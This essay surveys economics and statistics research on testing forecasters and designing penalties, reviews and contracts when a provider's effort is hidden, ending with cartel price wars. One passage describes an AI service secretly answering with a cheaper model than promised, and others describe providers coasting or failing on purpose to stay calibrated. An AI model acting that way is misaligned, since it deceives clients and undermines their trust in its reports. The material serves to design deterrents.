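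More elaborate tests have the same weakness. Suppose a test compares forecasts with outcomes, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) uses a minimax argument to show that there is a way to produce forecasts that will pass such a test on any sequence of outcomes. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to tests that use an infinite record. The only exceptions among tests of this form are mathematical curiosities whose construction relies on the axiom of choice.

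These theorems do not undermine the operator's test of a fixed promise, because they apply only to tests that an informed forecaster would pass whatever the true probabilities were. The operator's test is meant to reject a provider with a success rate of 0.80, even if the provider knows that rate and reports it truthfully. Once she has fixed the promise at 0.95, the provider can't adjust its numbers to suit its results.

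More simply, a provider that sets its own probabilities can promise too little. If it could succeed 95 percent of the time but would rather do other work, it can promise 0.80 and succeed 80 percent of the time. This is good faith, but the promise is not very useful to the operator, who can insist on a minimum probability or choose a provider that promises more. A calibration test can make this worse, because a provider that promised 0.80 and finds the work easier than expected must fail on purpose to stay calibrated, even though a success rate of 0.95 would also have kept its promise.

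### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass

Choosing the calibration test at random does not help against a strategic forecaster, although choosing tasks at random does help against coasting. Shmaya describes a result by Lehrer about an inspector who draws one calibration check at random from a large collection. Whatever probabilities the inspector uses to draw the check, Lehrer constructed a forecasting rule that passes it with probability 1.

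Scoring forecasts on more than calibration helps to identify knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, while the other always announces 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The informed forecaster scores 0, which is perfect, and the other scores 0.25. But a good Brier score is not evidence of effort, because a provider has some control over its outcomes. It can get a perfect score by always announcing a zero probability of success and doing no work.

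Bluffing is harder when there is a rival forecaster to compare against. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters is informed, to any desired precision, within a fixed number of periods. In the rain example, after ten days, the informed forecaster has given the actual weather a probability of 1, while the one who always says 50 percent has given it a probability of 1 in 1,024. In general, if one forecaster announces the true probabilities, the chance that a rival's forecasts ever make the record 20 times as probable as the true ones do is at most 1 in 20. The same bound protects a good-faith provider in the betting test.

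Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead check whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others made a particular forecast. The forecaster who always says 50 percent fails this check, because it rains every time the rival says 100 percent. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a true expert is guaranteed to pass, while a false one fails unless the true process belongs to a small set. The set is small in the topological sense, which does not give the probability that a false expert fails.

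To use either method, the operator needs someone else who can forecast the same outcomes, so a second provider working on its own tasks would not be suitable. An outside forecaster also has less information than the provider if it doesn't know when the provider intends to shirk.

The tester can also assume more about the process behind the outcomes. If everyone knows that the tasks are independent and have the same success rate, the tester can require the forecaster to name that rate and stick to it. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, note that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably name the long-run frequency exactly, but their test needs an infinite record. They also consider tasks that share an unknown success rate, where the forecaster claims to know how likely each possible rate is. A strategic forecaster can then manipulate any test that uses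 a finite record, however long, if an informed forecaster is likely to pass it, but there is a test using an infinite record that nobody can manipulate.

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a more practical restriction, considering processes that a forecaster can learn about from experience. Its test requires the forecaster to name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. An informed forecaster passes this test, and an uninformed one cannot manipulate it. Stewart relaxes a different assumption and shows that testing generally works if the tester has prior beliefs about the process and accepts a small probability, according to those beliefs, that a true expert will fail.

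A tester who assumes nothing about the process needs more than forecasts of what happens next. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, by Olszewski and Sandroni, showed that a test that a strategic forecaster cannot manipulate must also use predictions about what would follow events that never occurred. They later constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). A provider taking such a test would have to disclose in advance what it expects to happen, and so a good deal about what it plans to do, in situations it may never reach.

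### Making the provider pay to be tested

A provider that expects to fail a test can still gain from taking it if the test costs little and the reward for passing is large. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that knows whether its drug works and must decide whether to pay $10 million for a clinical trial. Effective drugs pass the regulator's test 80 percent of the time, and ineffective ones pass 5 percent of the time.

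| Profit if approved | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Company's expected gain from testing a drug it knows is ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | +$40 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million |

With a potential profit of $1 billion and the 5 percent test, companies have a reason to submit drugs that they know are ineffective. If they submitted 20 of these for every effective drug, 56 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective. The regulator can remove this incentive by keeping the chance of approving an ineffective drug below the cost of the trial divided by the profit.

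Bates and colleagues applied this reasoning to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming trial costs of $50 million. When the rules require two successful trials, a company can expect to lose money by submitting a placebo worth $10 billion if approved, but to profit from one worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, the company could expect to gain $444 million from the $10 billion placebo.

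They also proved a general result that connects payments to e-values. An agent with an ineffective product cannot expect to profit from the test if, and only if, every reward on offer is an e-value multiplied by the entry cost. In the running example, the provider could pay a deposit and bet on its own success. The operator would multiply the deposit by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, after each success and by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, after each failure. For a shirking provider the average factor is

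0.80 × 1.19 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 1,

so it gains nothing on average. For a good-faith provider the average factor is about 1.14, and after ten tasks it can expect 3.7 times its deposit.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) proves that payments based on e-values can prevent a provider from profiting by choosing to stop at a lucky moment. The principal can also pay in instalments that it cannot take back. A provider with a worthless product has at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching an evidence level of 4, and at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever reaching 8. For an entry cost of $10 million, the principal could therefore pay $20 million at level 4 and another $40 million at level 8, because the expected value of each payment to such a provider is at most $5 million.

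Agents may also choose how much evidence to collect. In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), a company whose product is worse than existing ones runs the smallest trial allowed, if it runs one at all, because small trials cost less and their results depend more on luck. For the same reason, the operator should not let the provider choose the length of a review.

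Entry costs can also keep out agents that deserve to pass. Hossain and colleagues count it as a regulator's error when a good product never enters a trial. This error matters most for drugs that would earn little. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), the regulator pays part of the trial costs.

Most of this research concerns hidden quality. Bates and colleagues state that no hidden action affects the outcome in their model, since a drug either works or does not. A provider, however, can choose on every task whether to work in good faith. If it shirks on one, its deposit doesn't grow on average, whereas good-faith work would have added 14 percent. It will still shirk if other work is worth more to it than that growth.

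Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) study a hidden action in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*. A company sells access to an expensive AI model but can secretly answer requests with a cheaper one, and the client may leave at any time. They show that two common ways of paying for performance can fail. If the company is paid only when every task has succeeded, and the client leaves after the first failure, the company never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model. If the client pays for each success but leaves after the first one, the company receives a single payment whichever model it uses. In one pair of models they examined, the better one succeeded 1.2 times as often but cost 3.4 times as much, so the company would make more money from the cheaper one.

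Velasevic and colleagues propose paying the provider a fixed sum when the client leaves, provided that the record is at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheaper one. They calculate the smallest sum that makes it worthwhile for the provider to use the promised model, whatever rule the client uses to decide when to leave. The sum is larger when the promised model costs more or when the two models are harder to tell apart. A good-faith provider can still go unpaid, for instance if its first task fails and the client leaves at once. They show that a more lenient threshold would limit this risk but require a larger budget.

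The contract is designed to deter one particular alternative to the promised model. In a test with data from a public leaderboard, a contract designed against one cheaper Claude model also deterred every other Claude model listed. But simulations showed that such a contract can fail to deter other alternatives, even one that is both less accurate and more expensive. Coasting is another alternative. Under the same payment rule in the running example, a provider with 95 successes in its first 100 tasks could fail the next six in a row and still collect the full sum.

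## Penalties that make good faith worthwhile without detecting bad faith

A recipient may not need to find out whether a provider acted in good faith if she can make sure that the provider would gain nothing by shirking. Some of the payment schemes for long records work this way. A penalty for failure can also remove the gain from shirking on a single task, where a test of good faith would have almost no evidence to use.

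### A penalty for failure

In the running example, shirking frees the provider to do other work. Let g be the value of that work to the provider, and let D be a penalty that it pays whenever the analysis does not arrive. Shirking raises the chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.20, so it adds 0.15 × D to the penalty that the provider expects to pay. The provider gains nothing by shirking if

0.15 × D ≥ g,

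so D must be at least 6.7 times g. If the other work is worth $30, the penalty must be at least $200.

The operator doesn't need a long record or an estimate of how many providers shirk, because she doesn't use the outcome to judge whether this provider shirked. She only has to make sure the provider knows about the penalty in advance and believes she will collect it.

A good-faith provider still fails on one task in twenty, so with a $200 penalty it expects to pay $10 per task for bad luck. This is a third of g, and the reason is that a failure is four times as probable under shirking as under good faith:

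0.05 × D = 0.05 × g / (0.20 − 0.05) = g / (4 − 1).

With stronger evidence, good-faith providers pay less for bad luck, as the informativeness principle would suggest. In the earlier figures for easy and hard tasks, a failure on an easy task had a likelihood ratio of 16. If the operator penalises only those failures, she must raise the penalty to $250, but a good-faith provider pays only $2 per task on average. (This works only if the provider can't tell in advance which tasks are hard. Otherwise it would shirk on those.)

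The operator can also add the expected $10 to the fee she pays the provider and get it back, on average, in penalties. If she and the provider care only about averages, good faith costs her no more than it would if she could watch the provider work.

Small shortfalls are easier to deter than to detect. Suppose a provider gains $5 per task by letting its success rate slip from 0.95 to 0.94. Deterring this would take a penalty of $5/0.01 = $500 per failed task. That is large for a small lapse, but it works from the first task, whereas a test would need about 4,400 tasks to detect the shortfall.

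The operator needs to know roughly what shirking is worth to the provider. On a day when the other work is worth $50, a $200 penalty is too low to stop the provider from shirking. She could set the penalty at $333 to deter shirking on those days, but a good-faith provider would then pay about $17 per task for bad luck.

### Penalising a provider that everyone knows is innocent

If the penalty works, no provider shirks, so every failure is bad luck. The operator knows this, so she is certain of the provider's good faith before a failure and, by Bayes' rule, still certain after it. She must collect the $200 anyway, because a provider that expected her to forgive failures would have shirked.

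Chassang and Zehnder (2016), in *Rewards and punishments*, call this "punishment without guilt" and give a small example. If an agent behaves selfishly rather than considerately towards a second person, the agent gains 1 unit on average and the other person loses 5. Selfish behaviour also raises the chance of a bad outcome from one in four to three in four. A 2-unit penalty after a bad outcome is enough to remove the agent's gain, because selfish behaviour makes the penalty 50 percentage points more likely. The agent then behaves considerately, but still incurs the penalty a quarter of the time.

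A recipient who fixes the penalty in a contract can collect it without judging whether the provider deserves it. Penalties are a much weaker incentive if she decides on them after the event and dislikes penalising people she believes to be innocent. Chassang and Zehnder call this approach *intent-based justice* and prove that it can never fully prevent harmful behaviour. If everyone behaved well, she would penalise nobody, so they would have no reason to behave well. One of their examples is a manager who wants to stop salespeople from poaching one another's customers but will penalise only someone she strongly suspects.

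In the running example, suppose the operator penalises a provider only if it is more likely than not to have shirked, roughly the standard for American juries in civil cases. A failure multiplies the odds of shirking by 4, so it meets this standard only if more than one provider in five shirks. When fewer shirk, she never imposes a penalty, so shirking becomes attractive, but when more do, she penalises every failure, which deters shirking if the penalty is large enough. The share of shirking providers should therefore settle at about one in five. If her evidence were as strong as a failure on an easy task, it would settle at about one in seventeen. Chassang and Zehnder similarly find that the best equilibrium under intent-based justice approaches full cooperation as the evidence becomes nearly perfect.

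The result is different when good behaviour counts as a favour, such as a salesperson helping a colleague with a difficult customer. Chassang and Zehnder show that, with good enough evidence, an organisation can settle into one of two stable patterns. In one, people help and the manager rewards good results. In the other, nobody helps, and the manager attributes any good results to luck and rewards no one.

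### Risk aversion and limited wealth

Most people and many firms would rather lose $10 for certain than face a one in twenty chance of losing $200, a preference economists call risk aversion. A provider with $300, for whom every halving of its wealth is equally painful, would pay about $16 to avoid that risk. If the operator adds only $10 to the fee, this provider will turn the job down. If she adds $16, she gets back only $10 on average in penalties, and the other $6 compensates the provider for bearing a risk it did not create.

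Many providers also can't pay a large penalty. If a provider can lose at most $60 on a task, the operator must offer a $140 bonus for success to keep the $200 difference between success and failure. A good-faith provider then expects to receive 0.95 × $140 − 0.05 × $60 = $130. Of this, $30 makes up for the other work it gave up, and the remaining $100 is profit that the operator has to provide because the provider can't pay a larger penalty. The operator may reasonably decide that good faith isn't worth this much to her and prepare a backup instead.

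### Very large penalties for very rare outcomes

The operator could reduce losses from bad luck by penalising only outcomes that are extremely rare under good faith. Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, this can bring the losses from hidden action as close to zero as she likes, even when the evidence is poor. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) refer to the scheme by its nickname, "shoot the agent", in *Monitoring with Rich Data*.

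To use it, the operator needs more than two possible outcomes. Suppose that she gives each analysis a quality score, which averages 1 under good faith and 0 under shirking. In both cases, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. She sets a cutoff and penalises any score below it. If shirking is again worth $30 to the provider, the figures are:

| Cutoff | Chance that a good-faith provider pays | Penalty needed | Average cost to a good-faith provider |
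|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 44 | $221 | $5.02 |
| −2 | 1 in 740 | $1,400 | $1.89 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | $22,800 | $0.72 |
| −4 | 1 in 3.5 million | $956,000 | $0.27 |

The lower the cutoff, the more strongly a score below it indicates shirking. The penalty has to grow as the cutoff falls, because even shirking providers seldom score so badly. But it grows more slowly than the good-faith provider's risk of incurring it shrinks, so that provider pays less on average. The same reasoning applies to a risk-averse provider if we measure the penalty by how much it hurts the provider instead of in dollars.

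Any limit on what the provider can lose also limits how far the operator can take the scheme. If the provider can lose at most $1,400, the operator can't go beyond the second row. If she sees only whether a single task succeeded or failed, she can't use the scheme at all, because neither outcome has a likelihood ratio above 4.

The scheme also depends on knowing the probabilities of very rare events. If a fault in the scoring system produces a terrible score once in 1,000 tasks, a good-faith provider facing the $22,800 penalty pays about $23 per task on average instead of 72 cents. And the operator would have to be willing to ruin a provider she knows has done nothing wrong.

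*Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) describes a version that uses rewards. The principal pays a base wage plus a very large bonus that the agent has only a small chance of winning. This can come arbitrarily close to the result she would get if she could observe effort, but only if the agent is not very averse to risk. In the paper's main example, the value of money to the agent must grow faster than the square root of the amount.

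### What more data can buy

Frick and colleagues asked how quickly the cost of hidden action falls as the principal gets more data about a single choice. In their model, a risk-averse agent chooses once, and the principal then sees n independent signals of that choice. For example, an instructor might decide how much effort to put into a course, and each student then writes a review. They compare what the principal has to pay with what she would pay if she could see the choice.

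They found that the extra cost falls exponentially with n, at a rate that depends on the cheaper action that is hardest to distinguish from the one the principal wants. In the running example, this rate is about 0.14 per task, the same number that set how fast the operator's stake grew in the betting test. The extra cost halves roughly every five tasks if the provider's only alternative is to shirk on all of them. If the provider could instead choose a policy with a success rate of 0.94, the extra cost would halve only about every 700 tasks.

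A pass mark, with one wage for passing and a lower one for failing, is enough to achieve this rate. Pay proportional to the results does much worse, because its extra cost falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of signals. In one numerical example, the principal would have to pay about 16.1 if she could see the agent's choice. With 20 signals, proportional pay costs 0.65 more than this, while a well-chosen pass mark costs less than 0.01 more.

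The principal should set a lenient pass mark. A strict one fails some agents who did what she wanted, and she has to compensate agents for that risk. Passing some who shirked matters only if so many pass that shirking becomes worthwhile. As the data grow, the test deters shirking more than it needs to, so she should set the mark only just above the average result of an agent who shirks.

The effect is large in the running example. Suppose that the provider must decide at the outset whether to shirk on all of the next 100 tasks, which would be worth $3,000 to it, or on none of them:

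| Scheme | Penalty needed | Average paid by a good-faith provider over 100 tasks | Standard deviation of that payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each failure | $200 | $1,000 | $436 |
| Single penalty for fewer than 90 successes | $3,050 | $35 | $325 |
| Single penalty for fewer than 83 successes | $4,120 | 1 cent | $6 |

The last column matters most to a risk-averse provider, because the operator can return the average payment in the fee but can't remove the uncertainty. The lenient mark is by far the best by this measure, even though 27 percent of providers that shirked on everything would pass it.

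But it deters only wholesale shirking. A provider that shirked on half of the tasks would gain $1,500, and with a pass mark of 83 it would expect to pay only about $270 in penalties. A pass mark of 90 would deter that provider, but not one that shirked on 20 tasks. The penalty for each failure exposes a good-faith provider to the most risk, but it makes shirking unprofitable on each task separately. Frick and colleagues extend their result to agents who can change their action over time, as long as the changes are rare relative to the number of signals. A provider that can decide again on every task whether to shirk does not meet this condition.

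Frick and colleagues point out that lenient bonuses are common in practice. In a survey of firms that use bonus contracts, the most common answer was that 75 to 100 percent of workers received the bonus. Simple contracts may also be closer to ideal than economists used to think. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, a 2025 paper, found that the best contracts in several applied examples are simple and resemble options, as long as the agent's alternatives to signing are not too poor.

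Georgiadis and Szentes ask how much data a principal should collect when she has to pay for it. In their model, she watches a noisy running total of the agent's output, at a constant cost per unit of time, and decides when to stop. Under certain conditions on the agent's attitude to risk, her best rule is to stop when the total is a fixed amount above or below what the desired effort would produce on average, and to pay a bonus only if it is above.

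This contract resembles Wald's sequential test, which also stops at an upper or a lower limit, but the principal isn't trying to learn anything. She already knows that the agent made the desired effort, because the contract gives the agent a reason to, so only luck decides which limit the total reaches. If the upper limit is three units above the benchmark and the lower limit is one unit below it, the agent gets the bonus one time in four. The principal must still commit to paying for the monitoring, because the agent would have no reason to make the effort if she stopped watching.

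### Paying to be released from a promise

Sometimes both sides are better off if the provider can drop the task. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that either party can cancel by paying a penalty agreed in advance. These contracts avoid the long lists of excuses discussed earlier. Sandholm and Lesser note that such lists also tempt a party to lie about events that only it can see. Under a leveled commitment contract, nobody has to check an excuse, because each party decides for itself whether cancelling is worth the penalty.

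In one of their examples, a recipient needs a task done and might later find someone to do it for a price between 0 and 100, all equally likely. The provider might later receive another offer between 0 and 110. If they wait, the recipient expects to pay 50 and the provider expects to earn 55, so they can't agree on any binding price.

If they agree on a price of 52.5 and the provider can cancel by paying 20, it will cancel when it gets an offer above 72.5, which happens 34 percent of the time. The recipient then receives 20 and pays an average of 50 elsewhere. Overall, she expects to pay 44.8 instead of 50, and the provider expects to earn 58.9 instead of 55. Both gain because the provider drops the task only when it gets a much more valuable offer. Sandholm and Lesser calculate that any cancellation penalty between 2.5 and about 34 would benefit both parties at this price.

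If the recipient can cancel too, the provider has a reason to wait before canceling. With a penalty of 30 for the recipient and 20 for the provider, the provider doesn't cancel until its other offer reaches 87, hoping the recipient will cancel first and pay it 30. Sandholm and Lesser show that leveled commitment contracts can benefit both parties despite this bluffing. Bo An and Victor Lesser (2011) later let the parties negotiate the penalties along with the price.

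The recipient still can't tell from a cancellation penalty alone how likely the provider is to abandon the task. In the example, she can calculate the 34 percent only because Sandholm and Lesser assume that both parties know the range of possible offers. If the provider's offers could go as high as 220, it would cancel 67 percent of the time at the same price and penalty. An operator deciding whether to prepare a backup needs to know which figure applies, and a probabilistic commitment would include it.

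If the penalty fully covered her loss, she could ignore the probability, because she would be equally well off whatever the provider did. Full compensation may be realistic for a late analysis, but few physicians could compensate a patient for lost health.

Cancellation penalties also work only if the provider admits to abandoning the task. A provider that can neglect the task without anyone noticing, and pays nothing if it fails, will never pay 20 to cancel. The operator therefore also needs a penalty for failure, which should be higher than the penalty for cancelling early. A provider that has decided to do other work then has a reason to warn her in time to arrange a backup.

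### How people treat bad luck

All these schemes penalise providers for bad luck because the recipient can't see what they did. If she could, she would do better to base the penalty on their conduct. But people often penalise bad luck even when they know exactly how someone behaved. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, credit Baron and Hershey with naming this *outcome bias* in 1988. Baron and Hershey asked people to judge decisions in hypothetical cases. Outcomes affected the judgements even of people who had no stake in the case and had been assured that the outcome gave no useful information about the decision. Learning what happened to a patient also changed their opinion of how competent the doctor would be in future.

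Brownback and Kuhn tested whether the bias persists when real money is at stake and effort is fully visible. They paired 266 students as principals and agents, with new pairs in each of 13 rounds. The principal won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one, and the agent could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She always saw how many the agent had bought, and could then reduce the agent's earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took away.

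When principals saw the die before deciding, they took about $1.50 from the agent on average after a loss and about $0.50 after a win. Part of this gap arose because principals won more often when agents had bought more numbers. But among agents who had bought equally many, Brownback and Kuhn found that a win still reduced the fine by $0.67. Each extra number reduced it by only $0.36, so a losing roll cost the agent almost as much as buying two fewer numbers. In sessions where principals saw the die only after deciding, each extra number reduced the fine by $0.57, though the difference between the two kinds of session was only marginally significant.

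Fining the unlucky also did harm. A $1 fine led agents who had bought all four numbers, the maximum, to buy 0.19 fewer in the next round, though it led those who had bought fewer than four to buy 0.12 more.

Few principals tried to protect themselves from the bias. When Brownback and Kuhn let them choose whether to see the die before setting the fine, nearly 90 percent looked when it was free, and 30 percent looked even when it cost 25 cents. Agents understood the bias better. When they controlled the information, they revealed 85 percent of wins but only 46 percent of losses.

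Chassang and Zehnder offer an explanation based on fairness. A person may care about whether the agent gave the other party a fair chance, which leads to intent-based justice, or about whether the two ended up equally well off. If she cares enough about equal results, she follows what Chassang and Zehnder call *outcome-based justice* and takes from whoever did better to give to the other, whatever she knows about their conduct.

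Wanting equal results can be useful where conduct is hidden. In Chassang and Zehnder's example, if transfers cost almost nothing, the agent ends up with half of the two people's combined result. The agent then loses 2 units on average by behaving selfishly, instead of gaining 1. The threat of a transfer is also credible, because someone who wants equal results will take money from an unlucky agent without needing to believe the agent is guilty. But outcome-based justice ignores good evidence about conduct. Even if the principal knew almost exactly what the agent had done, she would keep making costly transfers to even out luck.

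Fairness can explain only part of Brownback and Kuhn's results. Their principals also responded to effort, which a concern for fair outcomes alone would not explain. Another 99 people, recruited online, set fines for agents in other people's games. They earned less than either player and had no stake in the die roll, but they still fined agents $0.28 less on average after a win. A separate group of 100 people saw one round of an agent's play and guessed how many numbers that agent had bought on average over all 13 rounds, with a dollar for an accurate guess. They guessed 0.16 higher if the roll had been lucky, even though they could see how many numbers the agent had bought in that round, so the roll gave no further information.

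## Repeated dealings and how much failure to forgive

A recipient who expects to deal with the same provider again can penalise it without a fine, by refusing to rely on it for a while or for good. She doesn't need a court to enforce this, and even a provider with little money has future business to lose. But she has to decide how many failures to forgive first. If she forgives too few, she will drop providers that kept their word, and if she forgives too many, providers can shirk without risk.

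### A tolerance that shrinks as the record grows

Rubinstein's *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (1979) studies this choice for offences that people may commit by accident. A driver with a dead headlight may have neglected the car, or the bulb may have failed a minute ago, and the police can't tell which. In a single encounter, society can deter neglect only by punishing every driver with a dead headlight, including careful ones.

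Rubinstein showed that society can do better when the same situation recurs without end. Let α be the probability that a careful person commits the offence by accident. The court punishes an offence only if the person's record is already bad, meaning that the share of past periods with an offence is above α + α_t. Here t is the number of past periods and

α_t = √(2kα(1 − α) × ln ln t / t),

where k is any number greater than 1. For the operator in the running example, α is 0.05. With k = 1.1, the formula gives her these limits:

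| Past tasks | Failures expected under good faith | Extra failures tolerated | Highest tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 14 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 48 | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 524 | 5.05% |

The tolerance has to shrink, but not too fast. If the operator always allowed one percentage point above 5 percent, a provider could shirk just enough to fail 5.5 percent of the time, and she would penalise it only a limited number of times. If she allowed nothing above 5 percent, bad luck would keep pushing a good-faith provider over the limit for ever.

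A tolerance of a fixed number of standard deviations would also be too strict. As with repeated checks at the 5 percent level, the operator would eventually accuse everyone. The factor ln ln t corrects this by slowly raising the tolerance, from 1.8 standard deviations after 100 tasks to 2.4 after a million. A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that, with probability 1, a good-faith provider then goes over the limit only a finite number of times. A provider also gains little by shirking. By the millionth task, it could use up the 524 extra failures by shirking on about 3,500 tasks, less than 0.4 percent of them.

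Rubinstein assumes that both sides care only about their average results over an infinite future. No finite period of shirking changes that average, so the policy gives a provider no reason to work properly on its first million tasks. A provider that cares about next month's income needs a penalty that comes sooner.

### Reviews in blocks

Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, replaced the infinite future with a long but finite one. Cooperation can then come close to the ideal if neither side departs from the agreement for a very small gain. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, modeled impatience by giving each player a *discount factor* δ, the value today of a dollar from the next task. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next task.

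Radner's scheme is the block-by-block review that providers exploit when they coast. The principal pays the agent a fixed wage for R tasks, whatever the results, and then counts the successes. The agent passes if the count is at most B below the number that the agreed effort would produce on average. After a pass, a new block begins and earlier results no longer count. After a fail, the two sides stop cooperating for M tasks, during which the principal offers only the terms that would suit her in a one-off deal and the agent does only as much work as those terms make worthwhile. Then they start a new block. In Radner's terms, an agent who makes the agreed effort throughout the block is following the "good faith" strategy.

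Since the effect of luck grows with √R, the margin B has to grow faster than that to cover almost any run of bad luck. It also has to grow more slowly than R, so that it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the block. If the operator in the running example sets B at a quarter of R^(2/3), the figures are:

| Tasks in the block | Failures allowed | Chance that a good-faith provider fails the review | Share of tasks that a provider with average luck could shirk on and still pass |
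|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 87 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 1 in 3,900 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 616 | 1 in 9 million | 8% |

Suppose the provider earns $40 per task when it works in good faith and $70 when it shirks, because shirking frees it to do other work worth $30. It earns nothing during penalty phases, when the two sides stop cooperating. With blocks of 100 tasks, penalty phases of the same length and a very patient provider, good faith earns it an average of $39.50 per task. Shirking on every task earns it $35.10, because it fails nearly every review. But shirking on ten tasks in each block earns it about $40.60, so minor neglect is still profitable, as it is with a single fine for missing a pass mark. Radner proved that if the penalty phase grows in proportion to the block, the agent's gain from shirking shrinks towards zero as the blocks become very long, and the principal gets nearly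 everything she was promised.

Only patient providers will respond to long blocks. If each task has a 0.999 chance of being followed by another, the relationship has a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 more tasks and a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000. Its chance of lasting 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000, so the provider would ignore a review that far away. As both sides become more patient, the recipient can lengthen the blocks, which makes false accusations and profitable shirking rarer.

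The scheme needs no contract. If the principal stops paying the agreed wage, the agent responds with a long period of doing only what suits it in the short run. Radner needs this threat because the principal may also be tempted to break the arrangement by ending the block early when an agent has already met its quota and is about to reduce its effort.

To keep the agent from coasting or giving up, Radner suggests paying it a share of the proceeds from successes above the quota and lengthening the penalty phase in proportion to any shortfall. The proofs also rely on luck being independent from one task to the next, so they would not generally hold if the agent learned at the start that all the tasks were harder than the principal believed.

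### Price wars that follow bad luck

Companies in a cartel face the same problem. They agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each can gain by secretly selling more. According to Clarke (1983), George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that apparent cheating in a cartel could just be an outlying observation. If the firms see the market price but not one another's sales, a low price may mean that a rival cheated or that demand was weak.

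Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members cannot observe one another's output. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete as they would without a cartel for a set number of periods before restricting output again. If they choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, no firm gains by cheating, because extra sales make a price war more likely. Every price war therefore follows weak demand, and every firm knows that its rivals have not cheated. The firms must still fight it, because ignoring low prices would give them a reason to cheat.

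The firms are again punished without having done anything wrong, but a price war costs more than a fine. Whoever receives a fine can return it on average by paying a higher fee, while a price war lowers every firm's profits and nobody in the cartel receives what the others lose.

The operator has the same difficulty if her only penalty is to stop using the provider for a while. With the earnings above, suppose she suspends it for the next seven tasks after every failure. Averaged over all tasks, including those missed during suspensions, a good-faith provider then earns 40/(1 + 0.05 × 7) = $29.63 per task, and a shirking provider earns 70/(1 + 0.20 × 7) = $29.17. Seven tasks is the shortest suspension that makes shirking less profitable than good faith. But a good-faith provider is still suspended 26 percent of the time, and the operator needs a substitute for each task it misses.

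In some settings, no other rule does much better. Vong (2024), in *Mediated Repeated Moral Hazard*, considers a worker who serves a series of clients. Each client appears once, sees the results of all the earlier jobs and decides whether to hire the worker. If the worker earns w from a job done properly and gains g by shirking, and a bad result is ℓ times as probable under shirking, then the highest average payoff the worker can reach is

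w − g/(ℓ − 1).

In the running example this is 40 − 30/3 = $30, and more patience does not raise it. Reviewing in blocks would not help, because a client who arrived after the worker had met its quota would expect little effort and would refuse to hire it.

The formula also gives a reason to forgive small lapses. Suppose the provider could gain $5 per task by letting its success rate slip from 0.95 to 0.94. A failure is only 1.2 times as probable after the slip, so deterring it by suspension would use up 5/0.2 = $25 of the provider's $40. Outright neglect would gain the provider six times as much, but deterring it uses up only $10.

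Vong found that a manager who keeps the record private can reduce the waste. After a long run of good results, the manager sometimes tells the worker in secret that a bad result on the next job will have no consequences. The worker shirks on that job, and the client doesn't know. The prospect of excused jobs makes the position more valuable, so the manager needs fewer suspensions to keep the worker from shirking on the others. Clients gain on average because the worker is available more often, although those who get an excused job lose. The arrangement deteriorates as bad luck accumulates on the worker's record. Eventually suspensions, which may be permanent, replace the excused jobs.

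### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Economists have tested Green and Porter's theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel operated openly, before the United States had a federal antitrust law. The members agreed on market shares, and each set its own rates. A railway that lost traffic could not be sure whether a rival had secretly cut its rates or shippers had sent it less freight for other reasons.

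Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data on grain shipments and prices between 1880 and 1886. He had to separate price wars from ordinary changes in the market, such as the fall in demand for rail when the Great Lakes were free of ice and steamers competed with the railways. He estimated one equation for demand and another for the prices the railways set, and allowed the second to switch between a cooperative level and a price-war level.

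The data clearly rejected the hypothesis that no switches occurred. Under the same market conditions, the price was about 66 percent higher in cooperative weeks and the railways carried about 33 percent less grain. Their revenue was about 11 percent higher, since 1.66 × 0.67 = 1.11.

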